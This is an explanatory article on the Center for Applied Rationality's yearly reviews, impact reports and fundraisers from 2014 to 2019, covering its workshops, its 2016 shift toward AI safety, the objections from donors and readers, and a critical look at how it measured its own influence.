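# The Center for Applied Rationality's annual reviews, impact reports and fundraisers, 2014–2019

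## What was CFAR, and what did it report each year?

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that taught thinking skills at short residential workshops. Anna Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch founded it in 2012, according to the EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality* page. From the end of 2013 to the end of 2019, with some gaps, CFAR published accounts of its work, usually in December and usually alongside an appeal for donations. In them it told supporters what it had taught and to whom, what the teaching had cost, and what good it believed the teaching had done.

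### Origins and purpose

According to Wikipedia's *Center for Applied Rationality*, CFAR originated on LessWrong, a web forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky started and filled with essays on how to reason well. CFAR was as closely tied to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that studies how to make advanced AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Salamon had worked at MIRI since 2008. In a 2016 New York Times article cited in Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, Jennifer Kahn explained that Yudkowsky kept finding that people struggled to think clearly about the risks of AI, and that in 2011 Salamon volunteered to work out what to do about it.

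The future CFAR was legally established in July 2011 as the Feynman Foundation, before it had any paid staff. One of the founding team later explained in a comment on LessWrong that some people had filed for nonprofit status "just in case", because approval takes so long. A few trial camps followed, and the foundation took its present name in July 2012, two months after MIRI had announced that name in its own progress report. MIRI had also been an organisation for teaching rationality, but it gave up that work once CFAR existed.

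Kahn's account puts AI at the very start, but CFAR first described its purpose to donors in much more general terms. In *Why CFAR?*, the post of 28 December 2013 that began the series, CFAR said its long-term goal was to produce people with the ability and the will to deal with the problems that matter most, "whatever the important problems turn out to be". It wanted a community that was competent at getting things done, had "epistemic rationality" (forming accurate beliefs, especially when data are scarce or wishful thinking is tempting), and wanted to do good. In the comments, Yudkowsky said CFAR would be generally helpful in situations nobody could foresee, including if MIRI's work failed, or succeeded but was not enough.

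CFAR's 2017 impact report says the organization was founded in the hope that it would develop and teach the art of rationality, and that some of the people it taught would then be more likely to work effectively on the world's most important problems. That statement does not name the problems, but in December 2016 CFAR had said it would concentrate on people tackling existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin to humanity's prospects. Its main focus would be AI safety, the effort to prevent a catastrophe from advanced AI.

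CFAR was a small organisation throughout. At the end of 2013 it had five salaried staff and two hourly workers who were roughly full-time. Two years later it split into Core, which ran workshops and operations under the newly hired Pete Michaud, and Labs, where Salamon led experimental work on the techniques. Galef stepped down as president at the end of 2016. Salamon, who had been executive director, replaced her, and Michaud took Salamon's old position. Timothy Telleen-Lawton succeeded Michaud in February 2018.

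### What happened at a workshop

CFAR called its standard introductory course the mainline workshop. It lasted about four days, and CFAR (2019) advertised 4.5-day retreats with classes on forming accurate beliefs, handling disagreements, finding honest motivation and building habits. Most workshops had around 32 participants, and a few had as many as 60. A reader commenting on CFAR's 2017 retrospective put the price at $4,000. CFAR offered some financial aid, particularly to effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. It also promised a refund to anyone who decided afterwards that the workshop had not been worth the fee. From 2015, participants received exercises by email after the workshop, and volunteers who had taken the course mentored them.

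One technique CFAR taught was goal factoring, which starts from something a person is doing or cannot bring themselves to do. They list the goals the action serves and its drawbacks, then look for another way to reach each goal or remove each drawback. CFAR's January 2017 case studies describe Benya Fallenstein, a doctoral student in Vienna who had already collaborated with MIRI on research. MIRI had talked about hiring her, but the idea felt impossible to her for reasons she could not easily put into words. Shortly after a workshop in July 2013, she went through the question with a CFAR staff member, using goal factoring among other methods, and worked out exactly what felt so bad about leaving her doctorate. She found that the drawbacks were fixable and planned a move to MIRI that avoided them.

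The "inner simulator" is CFAR's name for the part of the mind that forms expectations without deliberate reasoning. To consult it, a person pictures a specific future scene and notices how surprised they feel. For example, someone who has promised to finish a project by Thursday can imagine Friday morning with the project still not done. If the scene seems ordinary, they never expected to meet the deadline, whatever they told their colleagues. An employer can check their expectations of a new hire in the same way, by imagining that the person has left within six months and noticing whether that comes as a shock. CFAR introduced its class on the inner simulator in mid-2013, after participants had visibly suffered through a series of lessons on factual reasoning. It was the first class of that kind that they did not dislike.

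### The other programs

Everything apart from the mainline workshop counted as a special program. Many of these were free to participants, and many dealt with AI safety.

The oldest is SPARC, the Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition, a California camp for mathematically gifted high school students. CFAR has helped run it every year since 2012. Some of its classes are close to mathematics, and others resemble CFAR's own. By 2019, two of the instructors were former students of the camp, according to CFAR's *August Newsletter* (2019).

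SPARC's European offshoot, Euro-SPARC, took place in Oxford in July 2016 for school students from any country. The European and American teams had few organisers in common, so in 2017 the camp moved to London and became the European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR). CFAR still contributed staff in 2018, as its *May Newsletter* had announced. In 2019 CFAR made ESPR an independent organisation and lent it one employee for the changeover. Jan Kulveit, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute who had helped to start the Czech effective altruism community, led the new organisation. Operations moved to the Czech Republic, and ESPR now belongs to FABRIC, a nonprofit in Prague.

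The MIRI Summer Fellows Program (MSFP) was for adults who might become alignment researchers. CFAR ran the first one in July 2015, with MIRI's money, as a three-week training for people with strong mathematical backgrounds. In 2017 MIRI did not need the program, but CFAR held it anyway as the AI Summer Fellows Program (AISFP). CFAR and MIRI's *MIRI Summer Fellows Program applications open* (2019) calls the 2019 program the fifth, a count that must include the 2017 one. By then the two organisations were running it jointly for 31 mathematicians, programmers and researchers, who spent part of the 14 days attempting their own research.

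In 2016, CFAR introduced two shorter programs, which it advertised together with MSFP and Euro-SPARC. The Workshop on AI Safety Strategy (WAISS) was for people curious about AI safety and how they might influence the field. It offered about a week of training in forecasting and strategy, and included a place at a standard workshop. CFAR for Machine Learning researchers (CML) gave machine learning students and researchers a four-day rationality workshop, followed by a day of discussion about the long-term effects of AI.

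The AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS) workshops came later and soon became one of CFAR's largest commitments. MIRI and CFAR have run them together since February 2018, with eight in the first year. The workshops are meant to recruit and train programmers for technical alignment research, though mathematicians, physicists and others with strong technical skills may also attend. CFAR's *Progress Report & Future Plans* (2019) describes the curriculum as half rationality and half the alignment problem.

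CFAR also kept teaching alumni of its programs. It tried out four advanced workshops for them in 2014 and judged one, on clearing mental space, a failure. Another, a course for teaching assistants, grew into a training program for mentors. In 2017, CFAR ran two "Tier II" workshops that continued from the introductory course, though it admitted they were not yet as coherent. It also held a yearly reunion. Alumni events were usually free, but CFAR told attendees the cost per person and asked them to consider donating.

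In November 2017, CFAR's staff and MIRI's researchers spent five days together in what CFAR (2017) called an "attempted mind-meld". During the exchange, CFAR's curriculum director, Duncan Sabien, noticed that a question MIRI studies resembles one people face in their own lives. MIRI asks how far people should constrain an AI that knows more than they do and disagrees with them. Someone deciding whether to keep an old promise to themselves faces a similar question, because they now know more than they did when they made it. CFAR used the idea in its next Tier II workshop, though CFAR (2017) said it had little sense of what MIRI had gained.

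### The documents

After *Why CFAR?*, the reviews came out each December for two years. The second, CFAR (2015), followed a separate study of how participants had fared a year after their workshops. A few days later, in the first week of January, *Why CFAR's Mission?* (Salamon, 2016) defended the organisation's purpose at greater length. Timelines Wiki found no annual review for 2016. Two posts on the new mission and a set of case studies appeared that winter, but nothing covered the year's work and finances together.

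CFAR published no full review at the end of 2018 either, although it had promised yearly progress reviews and financial reports in *Metrics and Milestones*, a grant proposal to the foundation Open Philanthropy. Between August 2018 and mid-December 2019, it posted only newsletters on its updates page. The January 2019 newsletter covers allegations that an alumnus had caused serious harm, and CFAR's attempt to understand its own mistakes in the case. CFAR also skipped that winter's fundraiser because of the case.

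CFAR's reports of December 2019 cover two years and are spread over several posts. On 19 December, Salamon opened a public question session on LessWrong. It had 324 comments when GreaterWrong (2019), a mirror of the forum, listed it. The topics suggested in CFAR's *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA* (2019) included whether the organisation needed a less general name. *CFAR's 2019 Fundraiser* (Telleen-Lawton, 2019) then brought the posts together in a single appeal. The table lists the main documents from 2014 onwards.

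| Date | Document | Author | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 December 2014 | Annual review | Anna Salamon | Workshops, finances, goals for 2015 |
| 12 December 2015 | Longitudinal study | CFAR | One-year follow-up of workshop participants |
| 23 December 2015 | Annual review (CFAR) | Pete Michaud | Mission, first MSFP, finances, plans for 2016 |
| 3 and 12 December 2016 | Mission posts (CFAR) | Anna Salamon | The new focus on AI safety, with replies to objections |
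| January 2017 | Case studies (CFAR) | CFAR | Influence on three organisations and on individual alumni |
| 16 December 2017 | Impact report (CFAR) | Dan Keys | Alumni survey and interviews |
| 16 December 2017 | Retrospective (CFAR) | Valentine Smith, with a note by Pete Michaud | The year's programs and number of new alumni |
| 16 December 2017 | Fundraiser | Pete Michaud | Plans and budget for 2018 |
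| 16 December 2017 | Venue update | CFAR | Search for a permanent building |
| 27 February 2018 | Update | CFAR | Purchase of the venue, new executive director |
| 18 December 2019 | Financial overview (CFAR) | Timothy Telleen-Lawton | Income and expenses for 2018 and 2019, projections for 2020 |
| December 2019 | Progress report (CFAR) | CFAR | Work in 2018 and 2019, plans for 2020 |
| 19 December 2019 | Question session (CFAR) | Anna Salamon and colleagues | Answers on mission, plans and strategy |
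| 30 December 2019 | Fundraiser post (Telleen-Lawton) | Timothy Telleen-Lawton | Appeal for donations, guide to the other posts |

### How many people it taught

CFAR counted 550 alumni at the end of 2014, including 90 from SPARC, and 894 in June 2017. It gained 167 new alumni in 2016 and 275 in 2017. In the note that closes the 2017 retrospective, Michaud called this an increase of 61%, but it is 65%, a minor discrepancy. A 61% increase would have meant about 269 new alumni in 2017, so someone may have updated the count without updating the percentage.

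The longer comparison is less straightforward because CFAR did not specify whether the 894 alumni include SPARC students. If they do, the total rose by 344 in two and a half years. Since 167 people joined in 2016, that leaves 177 for 2015 and the first half of 2017. But CFAR ran four mainline workshops in 2015 and six in the first half of 2017, and at 25 to 32 people each, those ten alone should have brought in at least 250. If SPARC students are excluded from both totals, the number of alumni rose from 460 to 894. That leaves 267 people for the same periods, which fits the workshop schedule much better. This reading seems more likely, and it means the number of alumni nearly doubled between the end of 2014 and the middle of 2017.

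## Why did CFAR turn towards AI safety, and what came of it?

By the end of 2014, participants liked CFAR's workshops, but CFAR had doubts about what the workshops were for. Participants gave an average rating of 9.3 out of 10 when asked if they were glad they had come, and a random sample of people who had attended six to 24 months earlier gave 9.6. That December, CFAR told donors that the workshops did not test most of its hopes for the organization. It called itself an effective altruist project but had not yet shown that it was one.

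### The minimum strategic product

CFAR's workshop had been its "minimum viable product", a startup term for the simplest thing a young company can sell and learn from. For 2015 it wanted a "minimum strategic product", a program that would show the whole idea could work. It would have to make at least some participants better at figuring out what is true, more effective in the world and more inclined to do good there. Ideally, all three improvements would come from the same few mental skills. CFAR thought its existing curriculum already made people somewhat more effective, though it had no randomised trial to prove it. It rated itself lower on helping people figure out what is true and making them more inclined to do good.

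CFAR had struggled to teach people to form accurate beliefs. Staff had rewritten their class on Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, for almost every workshop. By the end of 2014, participants no longer rated such classes below the others, and an alumni workshop on forming accurate beliefs, held for effective altruists, had gone well. CFAR took this as a sign that people who already care about hard factual questions make good students of the subject, which was an early reason to teach a narrower audience.

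"Doing good" was vaguer, and one reader asked whether it just meant donating to effective charities. Salamon said it didn't. She wanted people who could work out for themselves what was worth doing, rather than people who copied the founders' initial beliefs. Another, more sceptical reader said that if CFAR really meant to spread the worldview that leads people to take MIRI seriously, it should say so openly. Someone replied that it was better to train people to think well, because if they then disagreed with you, you would learn something. The sceptic asked for evidence that CFAR trained people to think well.

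### The first summer program

CFAR's first goal for 2015 was to create a metric of how strategically useful participants were before and after training. It built a provisional version and started using it, but found it unwieldy and awkward to apply to people it knew. CFAR then dropped most of its declared goals to run the first MSFP, a summer program for possible alignment researchers. It reasoned that the goals had only been a way to test whether it could train people who matter for the world, and that MSFP was a better test. In December it admitted that it had not measured whether it had met two of its other goals.

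The swap was defensible, but it left CFAR without a before-and-after comparison. Donors got the client's opinion instead. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, called the program "a resounding success" and said that many participants had gained skills relevant to alignment research and that it had led directly to several MIRI hires.

One participant thought this was a little strong. They did not feel they had gained new skills, and it was not at all clear to them that anyone else had. They thought the hires were more than explained by people encountering new ideas, coming to accept various positions and making friends. Soares replied that he was not claiming the median participant had gained skills. By default, he would have expected the program to nudge a few people slightly towards alignment research, and he would have been very surprised if half the attendees had become alignment researchers.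 He considered it a resounding success to cause even one very talented person to become a researcher who otherwise would not have, and he believed that at least one of the hires would not have happened without the program.

Another defender counted two first-rate new researchers for MIRI, plus several others who would have been worth hiring with more money and staff. A sceptic found it odd to define success in a way CFAR could never use to advertise the program.

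Soares's reply gives the participant most of what they asked for. His original statement credited CFAR with developing talent, but his defence is about recruiting it. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality General Support* also cites recruitment, listing the 2015 program among its plausible examples of effective CFAR workshops because it appeared to have succeeded in recruiting researchers. One or two extra alignment researchers may well have been worth a summer's work when the field was so small, but they would not show that CFAR had found a way to make people think better, which was the point of the minimum strategic product.

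Another reader of the 2015 review was alarmed that CFAR had dropped the metric. The reader wrote that this was reasonable if CFAR had been measuring the wrong thing, but was also exactly what one would expect if the results had been bad and CFAR wanted to make that less visible. The reader was also concerned that CFAR had begun to write about a deep kind of rationality that puts people in touch with the caring already in them, and that its workshops seemed to be turning into a route into MIRI. It might all be fine, the reader wrote, but it looked a little too much like a change from "rationality enhancer" to "cult recruitment vehicle". CFAR apologised for its wording about the metric, which it blamed on a sleep-deprived editing marathon, and rewrote the passage. Its reply did not address the concern about recruitment.

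CFAR still officially aimed to help with every important problem. In the same review, it told readers that it hardly mattered whether they worried about existential risk, the million people who die each week, or the lack of progress in space travel, since better thinking would help with all of them. Its plans were more specific, and included a second MSFP and a workshop for promising AI researchers, the latter funded by a grant from the Future of Life Institute. It was also considering camps to find talented high school students and recruit them into existential risk research.

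### The argument of December 2016

A year later Salamon made the priority explicit. The argument CFAR published on 3 December 2016 starts from the view that general AI will be enormously important if it is ever invented, which is roughly the view in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. CFAR cared about an "existential win", a stable and good future for humanity, and thought AI safety mattered a great deal to getting one.

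CFAR thought AI safety was held back mainly by a shortage of good thinking, especially the kind people do together, rather than a shortage of people who endorsed the cause or acted on it. Making a safe AI is a research problem, and nobody yet held views that would solve it if everyone else adopted them. CFAR therefore saw little to gain from persuading people of its current views. It thought teaching them to reason better might achieve much more, and that the best people to teach were the few already working on existential risk.

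CFAR had three kinds of people in mind: AI and machine learning researchers who cared about AI safety and wanted to think better, effective altruists choosing careers, and "rationality geeks" willing to study how thinking works in such a confusing field. CFAR asked anyone who felt left out whether they would rather have bad rationality skills themselves or be killed by a scientist or policymaker with bad rationality skills.

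CFAR called the strategy "Brier boosting", as opposed to the "signal boosting" of an organisation that spreads its own opinions. A Brier score measures a prediction's accuracy as the squared difference between the probability given to an event and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A commenter pointed out that lower scores are better, so boosting them is the wrong aim. Salamon said the name was only a pun.

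The argument follows from its premises, but CFAR offered little evidence for the shortage it claimed. It mainly said that it had looked for an ultra-competent group that had everything under control and had not found one. The argument also assumes that CFAR can improve people's reasoning on questions this hard, yet truth was one of the areas where it had rated its own curriculum poorly two years before. If the shortage is of good thinking, counting new recruits is a poor way to tell whether the strategy is working.

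Salamon explained that "we believe" meant that CFAR as an organisation would act as though something were true, and that individual staff could think what they liked. After an open house for the new mission, she added a note to the post. The note began from the premise that "our aim is explicitly AI Safety" and promised that CFAR would still support a wider community and run some exploratory workshops unconnected with AI. One reader replied that they would be much happier with a CFAR that promoted rationality in general and had AI safety as one of its projects, even if its short-term activities looked almost the same. Salamon agreed that the framing mattered and deleted the note.

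### Cause neutrality

Many of the people who objected shared CFAR's concern about AI. Several told Salamon that CFAR should stay "cause-neutral", favouring no particular problem, precisely because AI safety was incredibly important. A neutral organisation could attract people who would be put off by an open focus on AI.

Salamon replied on 12 December in *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety*. She said CFAR would give participants all the information they would want from their own point of view, even where staff thought some of it misleading. It would introduce them to skilled thinkers regardless of what those thinkers believed, and let participants' values and arguments develop in whichever direction they led. As a general test, CFAR should do nothing to participants that would work less well if they knew how it worked. But she said CFAR would not give every use of rationality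 equal weight, because it was too small to pursue them all without doing most of them badly.

Valentine Smith and Julia Galef had joined in 2012 intending to create a cause-neutral organisation, and Salamon wrote in a footnote to the post that she had "goofed this up" with both of them. She said this came from poor planning rather than a scheme, as when people promise a friend something by Tuesday and then fail to deliver.

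CFAR also put a new mission statement on its website. Commenters on *CFAR's new mission statement (on our website)* complained of jargon such as "original seeing" and "double crux", and one said it read more like Salamon's thoughts on CFAR's identity than a mission statement. In the statement, CFAR promised to train a small number of people "in an unusually good position to help the world". Another reader asked whether there was any evidence that CFAR's participants were better placed than other people from rich countries with the same IQ.

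### The objections

The most fundamental objection concerns the effect on CFAR's own thinking. One commenter, who agreed that AI safety was important, feared that participants would feel even more pressure to accept the community's consensus on AI instead of thinking it through for themselves. A donor who had attended one of the first camps, in 2011, argued that if CFAR's staff all ranked AI risk first, and mostly taught and socialised with people who agreed, they would be tempted to discover and promote only methods of reasoning that supported that ranking. They would also miss techniques that people with other kinds of minds would have found, and they would get little feedback to correct them. Anyone can look up the average temperature to track global warming, but few people outside the AI safety field could tell whether a program had made AI safer.

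Salamon's promises address the first commenter's concern better than the donor's, because an instructor can give participants every argument on both sides and still be teaching methods developed among people who agreed with one another. Another reader offered a different defense of the change, arguing that if everyone in a group knows the others are committed to AI safety, they can make plans that depend on each other, and that CFAR would undermine this if it kept presenting itself as neutral. The reader admitted that the benefit would be hard to quantify.

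The commenter who had worried about consensus thought two organisations would be better than one. CFAR could go on teaching rationality in general while a new organisation worked on reasoning about AI, much as Open Philanthropy had split off from the charity evaluator GiveWell without replacing it. Salamon told CFAR's readers she guessed there was not enough money or staff to run a good separate organisation. Galef was about to launch Convergence, a small spin-off under CFAR's auspices with no opinions on AI, to help effective altruists and people in technology and academia talk through their disagreements. The commenter guessed that two organisations were already feasible, or would be within a few years, and that the general one should keep CFAR's name.

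Trust was another concern. A participant who had really enjoyed that May's workshop said they had been willing to go partly because CFAR was separate from MIRI, "or at least pretends to be separate", given that the two shared staff and an office. They fully supported rationality but were very sceptical of much of MIRI's work on AI. They also dreaded the social consequences, since the people they knew already associated "rationalists" with AI safety, which had an image problem. Salamon's assurance that the ordinary workshops would continue, with about as much development work as before, partly addressed these concerns. She wanted to keep the workshops because an independent community made the art of rationality better and more honest, and because CFAR still needed the fees.

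Some donors left. The donor from the 2011 camp, a lawyer working on homelessness, expected to stop giving, and was also disappointed that five years of rationality training had not produced a wave of conspicuously successful people. Another had held back in earlier years because CFAR seemed to be pushing particular causes without admitting it, and now would not give it "even 1 cent". Others welcomed the change. One reader planned to keep donating, and another was relieved that CFAR was being open about its goals.

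### AI Risk for Computer Scientists

CFAR pursued its new mission most fully through the AIRCS workshops, which it ran with MIRI from 2018. According to CFAR's December 2019 progress report, these workshops took about a third of staff time. With AIRCS and MSFP, roughly half of CFAR's workshop output now served technical AI safety. Mainline workshops, reunions and alumni workshops unrelated to AI made up about 30% of the days staff spent on workshops over the two years.

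CFAR reported that 12 AIRCS graduates had gone on to jobs or internships in technical AI safety, and claimed a "non-trivial" causal role in nine of those cases. Three of the 12 had since left their positions. MIRI had hired six people who came through the workshops. These numbers are meaningful in a field with few researchers, but CFAR was judging its own influence, and a non-trivial role may be far from decisive. Counting people who entered the field was a natural measure for MIRI, which wanted to hire, but it cannot show whether anyone in AI safety was thinking better, and good thinking was what was scarce according to the 2016 argument.

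In the December 2019 question session, Salamon accepted that AIRCS did well by the usual measures of outreach and career change, but said this was a poor way to see its main purpose. Taking the prospect of transformative AI seriously is disorienting, she wrote, often more so than losing a childhood religion. People become unsure whether they may spend money on themselves, or whether ordinary moral rules still hold when the stakes are so large. Some go to the beach with friends to avoid burning out and find they can no longer take an interest in what their friends are saying. AIRCS was meant to help people think about AI without losing their common sense. Many came to several workshops, with months of ordinary work or study in between to digest what they had heard.

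The same concern explains why CFAR kept its general workshops when effective altruists asked why it did not teach only AI safety. Salamon said CFAR would be less stable without the general workshops. She called it tricky and scary to spread unusual mental techniques, and said CFAR needed thoughtful people from many backgrounds to say when a technique was a terrible idea or was disrupting their lives. Techniques tested only on alignment researchers might not suit anyone else.

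This statement of purpose was much clearer than the one CFAR had published in 2016, but it came three years late. CFAR admitted in the progress report that it had explained its goals badly, and it set a goal for 2020 of closing the gap between what it did and what people thought it did. Staff had been joking for months about renaming the organization the "Center for Bridging between Common Sense and Singularity Scenarios", though Salamon told a reader that the need for clarity behind the joke was serious.

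### Looking back

Salamon's 2022 account makes 2016 look less like a change of direction. When a reader asked how open CFAR had been about mixing rationality training with advocacy for AI safety, she said it had varied from year to year. The first camps of 2012, when the group was still legally part of MIRI, had included a class or two on AI safety. CFAR then dropped the subject from its official program. AI safety remained a substantial motive for Salamon, though not, she thought, for Galef and some of the others. It affected whom she admitted and was one reason she tried to keep control of the organisation. She also wanted Bayes's theorem in the curriculum because she believed people needed it to follow the argument about AI risk.

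The reader who told CFAR in 2014 to be open about its motives was partly right. Some of the staff, but not all, had a motive that CFAR was not advertising, which fits Salamon's earlier regret over Smith and Galef. The 2016 announcement brought CFAR's stated purpose closer to one that its most influential founder had held from the start.

CFAR is running workshops again, on a smaller scale. It now works mostly remotely with a very small staff, including about eight part-time curriculum developers who test new material on volunteers and each other. Its home page lists upcoming four-day workshops separately from reviews of its "Classic (pre-2020)" ones, and reports 1,317 alumni. CFAR invites participants to bring their own schools of thought and any "beefs with 'the rationalists'".

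## How did CFAR measure its influence, and what did it find?

In its December 2017 impact report, CFAR asked two questions about its success. The first was how it affected people, and the second was what those people then did for the world, particularly about AI risk, that they would not have done without CFAR. CFAR had better data on the first question, but by 2017 it cared more about the second.

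### The trial of 2012

CFAR's first and most rigorous attempt at measurement was a randomized trial in 2012. It randomly admitted 15 of 32 applicants to its early camps and kept the other 17 as controls. CFAR told donors in *Why CFAR?* that income, happiness and exercise had not visibly risen after a year. One reader was glad that CFAR had run a trial but disappointed that it seemed to do so little with the bad news. A staff member replied that CFAR had never thought those gains likely. The staff member said CFAR had asked a few people many questions to learn which ideas deserved a proper test, knowing that a single positive result would probably be a fluke.

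Two results were positive, those for emotional stability and general self-efficacy (a person's confidence that they can solve the problems they meet). Both these and the disappointing results are weak evidence because the groups had only 15 and 17 people. With groups that small, a comparison of final scores has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about one standard deviation, which would be a very large effect for a few days' teaching.

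CFAR had also interviewed people about intellectual topics before the camps and rated how well they reasoned. The ratings proved unreliable and took a lot of work, so CFAR never held the follow-up interviews. By December 2015 it still had not published the trial's full results. A former member of a comparison group complained that this made them trust CFAR's newer data less. Dan Keys, who ran CFAR's surveys, agreed that holding the results back had been a mistake.

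### A year after the workshop

The newer data came from a larger study with no control group, Keys's *2015 Longitudinal Study*. Of the 196 people who filled in a survey about a week before a workshop, 135 filled in another about a year later. The study gives each change as an effect size, d, which is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the pre-workshop scores. A d of 0.3 would put the average participant at the 62nd percentile of those scores.

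A second randomised trial would have meant finding people who wanted to attend and then keeping them away for a year, which Keys considered too expensive. Reliably detecting an effect size (d) of 0.3 from final scores alone takes about 175 people in each group, so CFAR would have had to turn away five or six workshops' worth of willing customers.

Thirteen of the 24 measures in Keys's summary improved significantly, when about one would be expected to by chance. Five would remain significant after a strict correction for running so many tests. The largest gain, 0.45, was in how people said they approached projects: whether they planned the tasks, thought ahead about obstacles, looked into similar attempts and finished the project. The next largest gains were in finding emotions a help rather than a hindrance (0.41) and in satisfaction with work, school or career (0.36). Participants also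 said they found a new technique that worked for them every 59 days, compared with every 98 days before.

Income and hours of productive work did not change significantly, though Keys was unsure that longer hours would be an improvement. The study had little chance of finding a change in cognitive biases. Keys gave each question to half the participants before the workshop and to the other half afterwards, so that nobody would remember it from the first time, but this left small groups. The participants as a whole also showed no significant bias to begin with on three of the four biases.

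The fourth test was a puzzle. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, whether or not Anne is married. Before the workshop 34% got it right, and afterwards 43% did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So the study provided a fair amount of evidence about whether people felt more effective, but very little about whether they reasoned better.

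### Would they have improved anyway?

Keys considered four ways the gains might be misleading. The first is that participants may simply have learned which answers CFAR likes. Keys thought this was a particular risk for planning around obstacles and finding emotions helpful, because workshops teach that both are good. Finding emotions helpful was the second-largest gain in the study, and planning around obstacles contributed most to the largest gain.

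To get around this problem, CFAR had also asked two friends of each participant to describe the participant before the workshop and again a year later. In December 2015 Keys was finishing the data collection and promised to report the results, but CFAR does not seem to have published them. This is the study's most serious gap, because the friends were the only respondents who had not taken the course.

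Missing replies are less of a worry. If the 61 people who never answered the second survey had not changed, the true effects would be 69% of the published ones, and an effect of 0.45 would become 0.31. Keys thought this too pessimistic and looked at the order in which people had replied. On a combined score of the measures that had improved, the first tenth to reply had gained far more than everyone else, but after that the gains barely declined. Projecting this trend onto the missing people lowered the average gain only from 0.54 to 0.51. Keys also followed up with late responders from two workshops until 88% had answered, and their average gain was again 0.54.

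People in their twenties might also have improved without CFAR. Conscientiousness does rise at that age, but only by about 0.03 a year, compared with 0.24 in the study. Keys also checked whether gains depended on the time between the two surveys, which ranged from 190 to 564 days. If participants had been improving steadily on their own, those with longer gaps should have gained more, but they didn't. This is good evidence against steady growth, but weaker evidence against a burst of self-improvement that starts around the time someone books a course. The rise in satisfaction with romance does look like something that could have happened without CFAR. It came mainly from more people having partners, 67% compared with 58% before, while people with partners were about as satisfied as they had been.

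The last possibility is that people come to a workshop at a low point and then recover. The feeling that life was stuck fell by 0.31, as it would if this were happening. But many participants book months ahead, so some of the recovery would happen before the first survey. Beyond that, Keys could only ask CFAR's staff, without explaining why, whether people tend to arrive at a high point (up to +10) or a low one (down to −10). The five who replied gave an average of 0.4, but all stressed that they were guessing, so it is hard to put much weight on their answers.

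Readers suggested remedies. One wanted CFAR to publish its planned analyses in advance, and proposed comparing participants with people who had wanted to come but couldn't make the dates. Keys replied that there would be too few such people. CFAR had considered surveying LessWrong readers, newsletter subscribers or rejected applicants instead, but decided against it for this study.

The 2017 report left out all these measures. *No standard metric for CFAR workshops?*, a LessWrong post, asked why and proposed using Raven's matrices, a test of abstract reasoning. Keys replied that CFAR was still collecting the personality data, but that the report was about alumni's effect on the world, to which a modest rise in conscientiousness seemed less relevant. Keys saw such measures as a sanity check that the workshop was doing something. They were not much use for improving it, because the results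 came months later, needed data from several workshops to stand out from the noise, and could not show the effect of a single class. Keys could also imagine somebody becoming a superb practical problem-solver with hardly any change in their Raven's score.

### Counting increases in expected impact

CFAR surveyed all its alumni in May 2016 and again in June 2017. It asked whether their positive impact on the world had grown because of CFAR and, if so, what they were doing differently. Staff then read each reply and credited the person with an "increase in expected impact" (IEI) if three things seemed true: their current path was high-impact, it was substantially better than their old one, and CFAR had played a significant part in the change.

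CFAR's threshold for donors was either $5,000 given to effective charities or plans to give 5% of income. To meet the $5,000 threshold, a donor had to have given at least that much, at least $5,000 more than before, and at least $5,000 more than they would have without CFAR.

Of 894 alumni, 159 qualified, or 18%. CFAR sorted them by their main kind of work.

| Main kind of impact | Alumni |
|---|---|
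| Donations | 32 |
| On the way to a career in technical AI safety, with no job or track record there yet | 28 |
| Other effective altruist work, or a path towards it | 27 |
| Work with effective altruist or AI organisations other than MIRI and CFAR | 19 |
| Running local groups or events | 17 |
| Work at or with MIRI | 15 |
| Work with CFAR, ESPR or SPARC | 13 |
| Other | 8 |

The total is hard to interpret. About half the alumni never answered, and staff recorded roughly a quarter of those who did as "no IEI" because they had written too little to judge. Both make the count too low. But the count may also overstate CFAR's influence, because 28 of the 159 had not yet done any relevant work, and 13 were counted for working with CFAR or its camps, which is an achievement only if CFAR's programs are worth running. Only 34 had worked with MIRI or another outside organisation in the field.

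### Why AI programs came out ahead

A $5,000 donor and the founder of the charity that receives the money each count as one IEI, so CFAR also rated the size of each increase from 0.1 to 10. After this weighting, participants in its AI-focused programs (MSFP, WAISS and CML) gained about 3.3 times as much as participants in mainline workshops. CFAR later used this ratio to forecast its 2018 results.

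The 3.3 is the average of two estimates, because CFAR had no easy way to tell which program had changed a person who attended several. The first method gave every program a person attended full credit for that person's increase, which produced a ratio of 3.7. The second gave all the credit to the first program the person attended, which produced 2.9. For example, suppose an alumna with a rated increase of 6 went to a mainline workshop in 2014, MSFP in 2015, and both WAISS and CML in 2016. The first method gives 6 points to each of the four programs, 24 in total. The second gives 6 to the mainline workshop and none to the three AI programs.

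The two methods give similar answers, so the choice between them hardly matters. Who attended matters more. CFAR recruited for the AI programs among people who already looked likely to work on AI safety, and they would probably have scored higher regardless of the teaching. The ratio is also per participant, and MSFP was several times as long as a mainline workshop, so the AI programs' lead per day of teaching could be much smaller or zero.

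CFAR thought that impact varied by more than a factor of a hundred, the full width of its rating scale, and that rating someone an 80 or a 200 instead of a 10 would greatly change the total. It acknowledged that it had no good way to choose between those numbers.

### The interviews

In July 2017 CFAR asked 29 of its highest-impact alumni for 20-minute interviews, favouring people whose work was relevant to existential risk and leaving out those whose impact came mainly from working at CFAR. It ended up with 22 profiles. Two people did not reply or did not want a profile, and in five cases CFAR concluded that it had not affected the person's path much.

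CFAR had picked the 29 partly because it seemed plausible that CFAR had played a role, but after a short conversation it ruled that out for five of them, nearly one in five of the people it could assess. Most of the 159 never had such a conversation. If CFAR had interviewed them and dropped the same share, about 30 would have been removed, though the share could well have been different.

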